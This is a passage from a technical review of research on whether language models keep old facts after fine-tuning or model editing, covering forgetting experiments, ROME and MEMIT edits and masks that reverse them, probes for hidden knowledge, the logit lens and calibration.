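Whether the model could still answer depended on how it learned the later facts, and hardly at all on the text that taught it the original fact. The effect may partly come from the size of the weight changes, since repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did.

To see what remained of each fact, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence that stated it. They scaled this so that 0 is the value in the original model and 1 is the value just after training on the fact. Chang and colleagues used a similar measure, retainability, for pretraining.

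Twenty facts and three training runs gave at most 60 combinations of fact and run. In 54 of them, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about the fact, yet the fact's standard sentence kept a median of 69% of its original gain.

The wrong answers suggest that later facts had displaced these ones. Of the model's 327 wrong responses to questions about them, 225 contained content from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues describe these responses in the main text as giving the newest fact, but their appendix counts content from any later fact. The appendix's more cautious wording is the better guide because the appendix gives the actual counts.

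A retained share of 69% can also overstate how much of the probability remains, because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose a sentence starts with a total log-probability of −40, rises to −10 after training and later falls to −19.3. It has kept 69% of its gain and is about a billion times as probable as it was originally, but it is about 11,000 times less probable than it was just after training.

Some of the retained gain may not be specific to the fact. Training a model on twenty short declarative sentences could make similar sentences more probable, even ones it never saw. Ren and Sutherland found a similar effect: answers to other training questions became more probable even when they followed the wrong question. In the example above, the sentence's log-probability is still 20.7 above its original value. If comparable unseen sentences had risen by 15, only 5.7 of that gain would be specific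 to the fact. O'Neill and colleagues report no scores for sentences the model never trained on, so we can't tell how large this general gain was.

The score also comes from a single sentence per fact, worded much like the repeated training text. A model might retain most of a sentence's wording and still have no usable link from a question to its answer. A more direct test would score the forgotten answer, the later fact's content, and an invented answer absent from the training data, each after the question itself. If the forgotten answer scored well above the invented one, that would show the later fact had outranked the forgotten answer.

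O'Neill and colleagues checked whether training had damaged the model's general ability to answer. When a prompt stated a new invented fact, the model's accuracy on questions about it fell from 83.3% to 73.9% over the twenty facts. Its accuracy on a mix of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting tasks fell further, from 81.0% to 62.3%. But they report these checks for varied training, while the 54 failures came from training on repeated statements. General damage could therefore explain more of those failures than the checks suggest.

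The researchers acknowledge that they didn't recover any forgotten fact, from hidden states or by other means. Their result makes complete erasure less likely in these 54 cases, but it doesn't show whether the facts were outranked by other answers, inaccessible or partly erased.

### Recall that collapses and returns

Palit and colleagues produced forgetting that reversed itself, which is stronger evidence that the facts had survived. They trained a small language model on biographies of 4,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, then gave the 2,000 people in group A answers from one half and the 2,000 in group B answers from the other.

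Once the model knew all these facts, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half. They never showed it the original biographies again. Its recall of group A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** recall fell to 12% within about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
- **Recovery:** recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts.
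- **Erosion:** recall then declined slowly and didn't return.

This model had no feed-forward layers. A version with them followed the same course but fell less far, to 53% at step 30, then climbed to 93% and later declined to 75%. Recall of group B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly without a collapse.

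At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of group A's facts, but for 86% of the group's facts it still ranked the correct answer first within group A's half of the answers. In almost all of these cases, an answer from the other half ranked higher. Palit and colleagues call this a loss of access, but in the terms used above, group B's answers had outranked the old ones. A researcher who looked only at each question's top answer would have concluded that the model had lost most of group A's facts.

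The conclusion can therefore depend on when the checkpoint is taken. The lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size. By then the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts, so the share of new facts learned was a better guide to the lowest point than the number of steps. That range applies only to this set of 500 people. With 125 new people, the model had learned 89% of the new facts at the lowest point.

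### The common shift and normalisation

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a simpler network that they could analyse mathematically. Each fact i has a key, a list of numbers that represents its question. The key combines a part μ that all questions share with a part e_i of its own:

k_i = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e_i

The value of α sets how similar the questions are. Questions to a real model about two people's birthplaces are similar because they differ only in the name. The network multiplies the key by a matrix W_1 to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and multiplies it by another matrix W_2 to get the logits.

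A training step on a new fact changes W_1, which moves the hidden state of every fact with an overlapping key. Any two keys overlap by about α. If δ is the average slope of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states, the hidden state of each old fact a moves at a rate of approximately

dh_a/dt ≈ −α × δ

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. Because the new answers all come from one half, this shift raises that half's logits for both old and new questions. The shift hardly changes the relative positions of the old hidden states, so most of group A's answers keep their order within their own half.

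Normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, deepens the collapse at first. Because the length is fixed, a larger common shift shrinks the part that encodes the individual fact. If the shift grows as long as the individual part and is at right angles to it, rescaling reduces the individual part to 1/√2, or 71%, of its former size. In the researchers' simulations, the old facts' individual parts shrank by about a third.

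Early in fine-tuning, this shrinkage lowers the loss, because the new facts' individual parts still favour wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts favour the right answers and the common shift gets in the way, so training reduces it. If s is the length of the shift and σ the length of the individual part, the direction of change depends on the sign of

σ × γ_shared − s × γ_individual

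Each γ measures how much that part of the hidden state favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The shared γ soon falls to about zero, because the shift can select the right half but not the right answer within it. The individual γ starts below zero, which makes the shift grow. As the model learns the new facts, the individual γ rises above zero and the shift shrinks. Without normalisation, the individual term disappears from the equation, and in the simulations the old facts never recovered.

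The slow erosion has a different cause. Training on the new people also moves each old hidden state a little in its own direction, and nothing in the equations reverses those movements. When the simulated network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as it gave the answer from a randomly chosen new fact.

Palit and colleagues tested this account in the trained language models by subtracting the average change in the old facts' logits since the start of fine-tuning. That removed the collapse and left only the erosion. In the version with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

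The distinction also predicts how well retraining will work. In the simpler network, the researchers mixed 16 of the 128 old facts back into training. When recall of the other old facts was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 50%, because the repeated facts counteracted the shift that they shared with the others. At the end of training, it raised recall only from 54% to 62%, because a few old examples do little for facts that have eroded individually.

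### Removing one direction from each weight update

The small models were designed to meet the conditions for a collapse, so Palit and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, which had been trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts from CounterFact, a dataset for research on editing facts in language models. The model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on new facts, either about invented people with randomly assigned attributes or about real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

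Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% during fine-tuning, although the training text contained none of them. The model had initially got 54 of the 422 facts wrong. For 47 of these, it ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer of the same type, but below something that wasn't an answer. Fine-tuning on documents that state facts made answers in general more probable, and every old fact that the model began to get right was one of these 47, so their correct answers had not been erased.

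Recall then collapsed. It later recovered in part for invented people, but for real products it kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a product's name suggests about its maker. A car model's name suggests a carmaker, for example, so the common shift keeps helping and training never removes it. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

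To find out whether a common shift was hiding the old facts, the researchers edited the weights directly. For each weight matrix, they calculated the update since the start of fine-tuning, ΔW = W(t) − W(0). Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits any matrix into simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in its input and adds to one direction u in its output. If all the new facts push the weights the same way, the largest part, σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ, should contain that shared push. In a typical matrix, this part made up about 15% of the update's squared size. The researchers subtracted it from each of the 112 weight matrices in the network's layers, tested the model, and restored the weights before training continued.

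| New facts and training step | Old facts recalled: as trained | Old facts recalled: largest part removed | New facts recalled: as trained | New facts recalled: largest part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products, step 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products, step 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

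Removing the largest part of the update brought back many of the old facts, including those that training on real products had never restored. As a control, Palit and colleagues subtracted a random part of the same size, which left recall unchanged. This rules out the size of the subtraction as the cause, but the control is weak because a random direction in such a large matrix overlaps with almost nothing the model uses. Removing the second-largest part would have been a stricter comparison.

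The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts, so it might simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. To check, the researchers compared the edited model with checkpoints from the ordinary training run that recalled the same share of new facts. With real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. When both recalled 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore restored more old facts than returning to an earlier checkpoint would have.

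None of the new facts in these experiments contradicted an old one. When a new value replaces an old value for the same subject, both values answer the same question, so the changes specific to that fact act directly on the old answer. Erosion might then account for more of the loss than it did here.

### What it means for an edit to succeed

Model editing does contradict old facts. It changes the answer to a single question by rewriting a limited set of weights, whereas other methods implant a fact by training on many synthetic documents. Two common editing methods are ROME, which changes the feed-forward weights of one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads the changes over several layers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of making a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium".

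Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, together with the CounterFact dataset of such false replacements. The usual test on CounterFact counts an edit as successful if

P(new | x) > P(old | x)

This checks only whether the margin is positive. It doesn't measure how far ahead the new value is or how probable either value is. An edit passes if "krypton" has 45% and "radium" 44%, and also if they have 0.02% and 0.01% while the model writes something else.

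The second case occurs in practice. Holmov and colleagues found that after ROME edits to a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, the new value was almost always more probable than the old one, but its probability averaged only about 0.02%. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, the average was 87%. Both models passed the test almost perfectly, though only GPT-2 XL would usually have written the new value.

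Even when the margin is positive, the old value may also survive intact elsewhere in the network. ROME changes only one layer, and a model may be able to retrieve the same fact by several routes. If the edit only adds a stronger signal for the new value, the old value could return when that signal weakens.

### Switching edits off

Holmov and colleagues tested this by training a single mask to undo many different edits. The mask sets some of the weights in an edited layer to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 facts, each edited separately. They required it to make the old value more probable than the new one, to zero only a small share of the weights, and to keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. They then applied it to edits it hadn't been trained on.

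| Editing method and model | Weights removed from the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Holmov and colleagues summarise their result by saying that removing under 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of unseen edits. That is about right for edits made with MEMIT, but reversing ROME edits required removing 10% or more of the weights, and slightly less than 70% of the unseen ROME edits were reversed in Qwen 2.5.

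An edit counts as reversed if the old value is more probable than the new one. This is the reverse of the editing test and has the same weakness. The last column is stronger evidence, because it shows that the masked model's most probable prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. The mask could not have learned these particular facts from its training examples, so the information must have come from the rest of the network. On ten types of fact absent from its training, the ROME mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

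Some recovery would be unsurprising, because undoing enough of an edit must eventually restore the original model. Setting to zero the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most reversed over 90% of edits. But in GPT-2 XL, the weights that the trained mask removed had changed, on average, only about a tenth as much as the average weight in the layer, so the mask mostly removed weights that the edits had barely changed.

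Holmov and colleagues argue that these weights carry a signal that all the edits depend on. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, later attention layers respond to it too heavily, and the model stops outputting the original fact although it still stores it. Two results support this. The mask removed the extra attention, and when the researchers applied the mask while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

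The researchers don't report results for a random mask of the same size, which would have shown how easily general disruption can break an edit. Their tests of other pruning methods partly make up for this. When they removed whole columns of weights according to size or activity, they had to remove 90% to 100% of the layer to reverse 90% of edits, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the mask's success. The experiment is good evidence that the old values survived ROME and MEMIT edits, but ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer and may leave less of them intact.

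### Old answers after fine-tuning

*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often old answers reappear after fine-tuning. With every method tested, the models gave the new answer 97% to 98% of the time on the training prompts. The researchers then reworded the prompts and counted how often Qwen3-4B still gave the old answer. They also took the models that had learned the CounterFact updates, trained them on a different dataset, MQuAKE, and counted how many old answers became active again.

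| Method | Old answer, CounterFact | Old answer, ZsRE | Old answer, MQuAKE | Reactivated by later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 9.81% | 6.80% | 3.57% | 17.09% |
| MEMIT | 8.58% | 8.32% | 5.50% | 12.68% |
| F-Learning (forget the old fact, then learn the new one) | 7.07% | 5.57% | 1.20% | 10.53% |
| CoRSA (the researchers' own method) | 1.28% | 2.21% | 0.03% | 7.72% |

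Old answers that return after training on other facts can't have been erased. With LoRA this is true by design, because removing the added matrices would restore the original model exactly. The experiment measures how reliably the added matrices keep the old answer out of the replies.

Nguyen and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on MQuAKE and found that ordinary fine-tuning raised the new answer's probability but left the old answer's probability high. This fits a downward push on the old answer that weakens as its probability falls. CoRSA adds a DPO term that widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities. It also favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

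The researchers justify both additions with a lower bound on the margin. Let γ be the margin after the update, Δ the change in the weights caused by later training, and ∇m the slope of the margin. Let κ be a limit on how sharply the margin curves near the current weights. Then

margin after later training ≥ γ + ∇m · Δ − (κ/2) × ‖Δ‖²

The old answer can't overtake the new one as long as the right-hand side is above zero. Suppose later training contributes −1 through the slope and at worst −0.5 through the curvature. A margin of 2 would stay positive, but a margin of 1 might not. Two models that both pass the editing test can therefore differ greatly in how easily the old answer returns.

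The low rates for CoRSA are not evidence that it erased the old answers. CoRSA is also a LoRA method, so the original weights still contain those answers, and 7.72% of them became active again after later training.

A fall in old answers doesn't always bring an equal rise in new ones. On reworded CounterFact prompts, a model trained with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning gave the new answer 25.29% of the time and the old one 9.81%. With CoRSA, the figures were 39.71% and 1.28%. If these figures count what the model wrote, about 65% of replies after LoRA and 59% after CoRSA contained neither answer.

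### When later training undoes an edit

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, studied the opposite order, in which ordinary fine-tuning follows an edit. They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions, mostly tests of common sense. One of their editing methods, AlphaEdit, is designed to change facts without interfering with a model's other knowledge. After AlphaEdit changed 1,000 facts in Llama 2, the success rate on ZsRE was 93.23%, and LoRA fine-tuning reduced it to 50.45%.

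Cheng and colleagues call an edit erased if it worked before fine-tuning and failed afterwards. The term describes the new value and doesn't imply that the old one has come back. Their CounterFact results help show whether it has, because that test compares the two values directly. If a model had fully returned to its old facts, the new value should rarely be the more probable of the two.

| New value more probable than old, AlphaEdit on CounterFact | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
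|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 92.94% |
| GPT-2 XL, after full fine-tuning | 19.00% | 21.92% | 21.92% |
| Llama 2, before fine-tuning | 100% | 99.10% | 87.43% |
| Llama 2, after full fine-tuning | 48.00% | 48.60% | 48.46% |

In GPT-2 XL, the old value was again more probable than the new one in about four out of five cases. In Llama 2, each value was more probable about half the time, whether the researchers had edited 100 facts or 10,000. We would expect this split if fine-tuning had left the model with little preference for either value, and it isn't evidence that the original facts returned. Even in GPT-2 XL, a third answer may have been more probable than both.

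The published results for 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 are identical for CounterFact and ZsRE in all four fine-tuning settings, probably because of a copying error.

Fine-tuning occasionally had the reverse effect. Full fine-tuning raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL on ZsRE from 77.85% to 81.22%, although the new training data was unrelated to the edited facts. Cheng and colleagues call edits that start working after fine-tuning "emergent". In those cases, the new value was probably already close to being the model's top-ranked output, much as OLMo's 47 correct answers were before fine-tuning made answers in general more probable.

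A failed edit can leave the old value as the most probable answer, make a third answer the most probable, or leave the new value ranked just below the top answer.

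## What the output probabilities miss

A very low probability doesn't prove that a model has lost an answer, because its hidden states may contain information that never reaches the output. Some researchers look for this information by training probes to separate correct answers from wrong ones, and others by converting the hidden states of intermediate layers into probabilities. Both methods need controls, because they can find an answer that the model doesn't use or never learned.

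### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the possible answers. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and count the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If K is 1, every correct answer scores above every wrong one. K depends on which score is used, so one model can have several values of K for the same question.

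The researchers used three scores based on token probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, its per-token version (the exponential of the mean log-probability), and P(True), the "is it true?" score. They compared these with a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the model processes the question and a candidate answer. If the probe's K is significantly higher than every output score's, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

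Suppose a football club has replaced its head coach, Lind, with Okafor, and we score five names with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Lind (former coach) | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Marsh | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Reyes | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Okafor (current coach) | 0.0008 | 0.41 |
| Stone | 0.0005 | 0.02 |

Okafor is the only correct answer, so there are four pairs. He ranks above only Stone by output probability, which gives a K of 0.25, but above all four wrong answers by probe score, which gives a K of 1. There is about a 45% chance that none of 1,000 samples would contain his name.

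The probe estimates whether an answer is correct, so Lind's low score doesn't mean the model has lost the old answer. A researcher could search for outdated answers this way only by training a probe to recognise them.

### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues tested three post-trained models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions of four kinds: who someone is married to, who wrote a work, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used a separate language model to judge which were correct. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the dataset's own answer, so the researchers added it by hand.

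The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output score in every combination, so asking the model whether an answer was correct revealed more than the probability that it would write that answer.

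One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1% and "Volvo" 1.2%. The dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability near zero and never appeared in the samples. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The whole-answer probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the per-token version in two, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but scored it only 0.465, so it still rated the answer more likely wrong than right.

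For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% if the true answer must also have a probability below 1%.

Chance can explain few of these cases when the list of candidates is long. The paper's counts for the marriage questions imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question, and a random ranking of 200 answers would put the true one first once in 200 tries. Lists of manufacturers are probably much shorter, so the true answer is more likely to rank first by chance.

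### What else the probe could have learned

The comparison isn't quite even, because only the probe was trained for this task. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, so it may have learned cues other than the facts themselves.

It can't simply have memorised the test answers, because the researchers removed any training question that was also in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

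The probe also can't succeed just by recognising easy questions, because K compares answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows why this matters. From the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about a logic problem, a probe ranked attempts that would succeed above attempts that would fail 75.8% of the time. But on 1,164 further questions, simple features of the question and the model's confidence in its tokens predicted success about as well as the probe did. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe still favoured the right one in 74% of 73 pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read the same tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was also in the visible text.

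Gekhman and colleagues built their training pairs in a way that allows a similar alternative explanation. Every correct example was a greedy answer that matched the dataset's wording. The wrong examples were all sampled at temperature 2, which makes odd or garbled text more common. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer clean names in the dataset's style, and the true answers they added by hand have that style.

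Among the sampled answers, the one the probe scored highest was correct for 23.7% of questions, and the most probable one was correct for 22.3%. When the researchers added the true answer to the samples that lacked it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Hidden knowledge could explain this rise, but so could the probe giving higher scores to answers that match the dataset's wording.

A probe that reads the candidate answers without the questions would help separate these explanations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports this kind of control on a different task, in which a model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from premises. With the premises in the prompt, the probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time. Without them, it still did so 82% of the time, so the conclusion alone accounted for much of its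 success. Some invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but swapped their roles. On those, the probe scored 92% with the premises and 59% without, which is much better evidence that it read the result of the model checking the conclusion against the premises.

An older control, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), trains the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

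selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues report no random-label control. Testing on separate facts serves part of the same purpose, since a probe can't memorise labels for facts it has never seen.

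### Knowledge that is already in the logits

Villuri and colleagues also argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions was valid, and it answered "YES" every time, though only half were valid. But its logit for "YES" exceeded its logit for "NO" by more when the conclusion was valid.

| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
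|---|---|---|
| Gap between the "YES" and "NO" logits | 88.7% | 98.0% |
| Probe on hidden states | 96.4% | 98.9% |

The smaller model always answered "YES" because the gap was positive even for invalid conclusions. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "YES" raised its accuracy to 81% without using hidden states.

The same fault could explain part of the results in studies that compare a probe with a model's final choices, such as *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), where probes picked the right option more often than the models did. But it can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. Their probe also ranked answers better than their version of P(True), which compares just two answer letters and so ranks candidates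 exactly as the gap between those letters' logits would.

Villuri and colleagues tested their probe on synthetic logic and maze problems, so its small advantage over the logits may not carry over to factual questions. When the models wrote conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did.

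### Truth, endorsement and shared difficulty

Even a well-controlled probe may track whether the model judges an answer correct rather than whether it is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected correct answers that a model rejected when asked about them and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu took the average difference in hidden states between correct and incorrect answers to mathematics questions and used it as a direction for scoring answers about films, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, two for each of four models, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected correct ones.

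Lu selected these conflicts, so they don't show how often a probe is wrong on ordinary questions. But outdated facts can create the same kind of conflict. If a model still rates an old value as correct, a correctness probe may rank that value above the new one.

Another check is whether a different model's hidden states work equally well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. Overall, other models' hidden states usually predicted this about as well as the model's own, partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. Where they differed, a model's own hidden states predicted its success about 5% better on factual questions and no better on mathematics. The equivalent test for *Inside-Out* would rank Gemma's candidate answers with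 a probe on Llama's hidden states.

Studies also disagree about how well such probes transfer to new material. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models and found that common probing methods gave no reliable, transferable measure of truth and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

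A probe that fails to find a property is also weak evidence that the property is absent. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, a failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier can't read the property at that point in the network.

### Giving the model a start

We can also look for unexpressed answers without a probe, by changing the prompt and checking the replies. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. Across 16 open-weight models with up to 72 billion weights, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gain didn't come merely from starting the reply.

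If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.0001 and the rest has a probability of 0.95 given that token, the model will almost never write the answer on its own but will almost always complete it when given the first token. Reporting the first token's log-probability separately from the rest distinguishes this case from one in which the model can't complete the answer even with the first token.

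The cue fixed about two thirds of errors when the correct token had ranked second to fifth in probability, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

A cue also reveals part of the answer, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. As a control, Sok and colleagues compared correct starts with wrong starts of the same answer type and similar prior probability. The models continued the correct starts more confidently. But trying different first characters without knowing the answer helped little, because the models still ranked their own wrong starts higher.

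*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer cue, the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact, and counts the fact as encoded if a model can supply it after that text. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of facts when asked. The researchers suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be facts that a model can produce only in the right context.

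Some of this gap comes from the difference between the two standards. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but it counted as known only if the model answered all four questions, including two that reversed the direction of the fact. Three of the researchers had also worked on *Inside-Out*, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Reading probabilities from earlier layers

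The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows how candidates rise and fall inside the network, and it needs no labelled answers. A model normally multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix W to get its logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W × h_ℓ)

This gives the next-token distribution the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. Many versions first apply the model's final normalisation to the hidden state.

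We can then follow the margin from layer to layer. Each layer adds a list of numbers, d_ℓ, to the hidden state. Let w_new and w_old be the rows of W for the tokens at which the two values first differ. Leaving normalisation aside,

margin after layer ℓ = margin after layer ℓ − 1 + (w_new − w_old) · d_ℓ

Suppose the margin is +1.2 after layer 20 and −0.4 after layer 32, the last. The new value is 3.3 times as probable as the old one at layer 20 but only 0.67 times as probable at the end, because layers 21 to 32 add −1.6 to the margin. The model outputs the old value, although the new one was more probable midway through.

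Both values can also lose probability in the last layers while their ratio stays the same, so a fall in one value's probability doesn't by itself show that the other is now more probable.

The hidden states of early layers may not be in the form that W expects, and then the logit lens gives misleading results. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a list of numbers b_ℓ:

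p_ℓ = softmax(W × (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring p_ℓ as close as possible to the model's final distribution, while the model's weights stay fixed. The reading is therefore a prediction of the final output from the information at that layer. If the last layers regularly lower the probability of a certain kind of answer, training can make the correction lower it too. Such an answer might then lead in the middle layers under the logit lens but not under this one, so it's worth checking both.

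### Original and target answers across layers

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, used the logit lens on LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model, with 10,000 prompts. Before making any edits, they compared the first token of the model's original answer with the first token of the target answer they planned to install. In their example, the original answer to who won the World Cup is France and the target is Argentina.

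In the low layers, the original answer rose in rank at the last token of the subject ("World Cup"), while the target's rank hardly changed. In the middle layers, both rose steeply at the end of the prompt. Early in the high layers, the original answer gained probability and the target fell back in rank. In the final layers, the original answer also lost some probability, which the researchers attribute to those layers spreading probability more evenly over the vocabulary.

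Shi and colleagues think that the rise in the middle layers occurs because attention brings up every answer of the right type. A country could therefore rise after a question about the World Cup even if the model had never learned that the country won. As before, testing whether a model has retained an answer means comparing that answer with a similar value that was never correct.

The researchers then edited both low and high layers, which worked better than the other editing methods they tested. As with the edits for office-holders, this result doesn't show that the original preference came from those layers.

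Two models can also reach similar output probabilities by different paths through their layers. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to three small models, using sentences that people had completed. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities of those completions changed sharply between the second-last layer and the last. In Pythia-160M they rose gradually, yet its final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-2's. A sudden change at the last layer may therefore be normal for a given model and unrelated to a conflict between two answers.

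### Testing whether the model uses the answer

Probes and lenses show that a simple calculation can recover an answer from a hidden state, but not that later layers use the answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, describes evidence that a probe can learn to predict a property that is irrelevant to the model's own task.

To find out whether an early lead affects the answer, we have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes, as activation patching did for outdated office-holders. In the example above, we could remove the part of the layer-20 hidden state that favours the new value and let the remaining layers run. If the final margin doesn't change, the lead at layer 20 had no effect on the answer. We could also remove what layers 21 to 32 add along the direction that separates the two values. If the new value then wins, those contributions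 kept it out of the original output.

Being able to predict which answers will be right doesn't guarantee that changing a model's hidden states will improve them. Kirin pushed a model's hidden states along directions taken from probes. None of these attempts improved the model's answers, even though other probes on the same model could predict which answers would be right.

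## How post-training, prompts and written reasoning change the reading

Post-training, the wording of the prompt and any reasoning the model writes first can each change output probabilities even when the stored fact stays the same. An old value that was almost as probable as the current one can drop to almost no probability, or the reverse. Hossain and colleagues scored office-holders in base models, while Ren and Wu scored scene facts in a post-trained one, so their margins aren't directly comparable.

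### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. If it assigns a probability of 70% to each of its answers to 200 questions, about 140 of them should be right. If only 110 are, the model is overconfident.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compute it by sorting N answers into bins of similar probability:

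ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. If the 200 answers above are right 55% of the time, and another 300 have a mean probability of 95% and are right 90% of the time, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.09.

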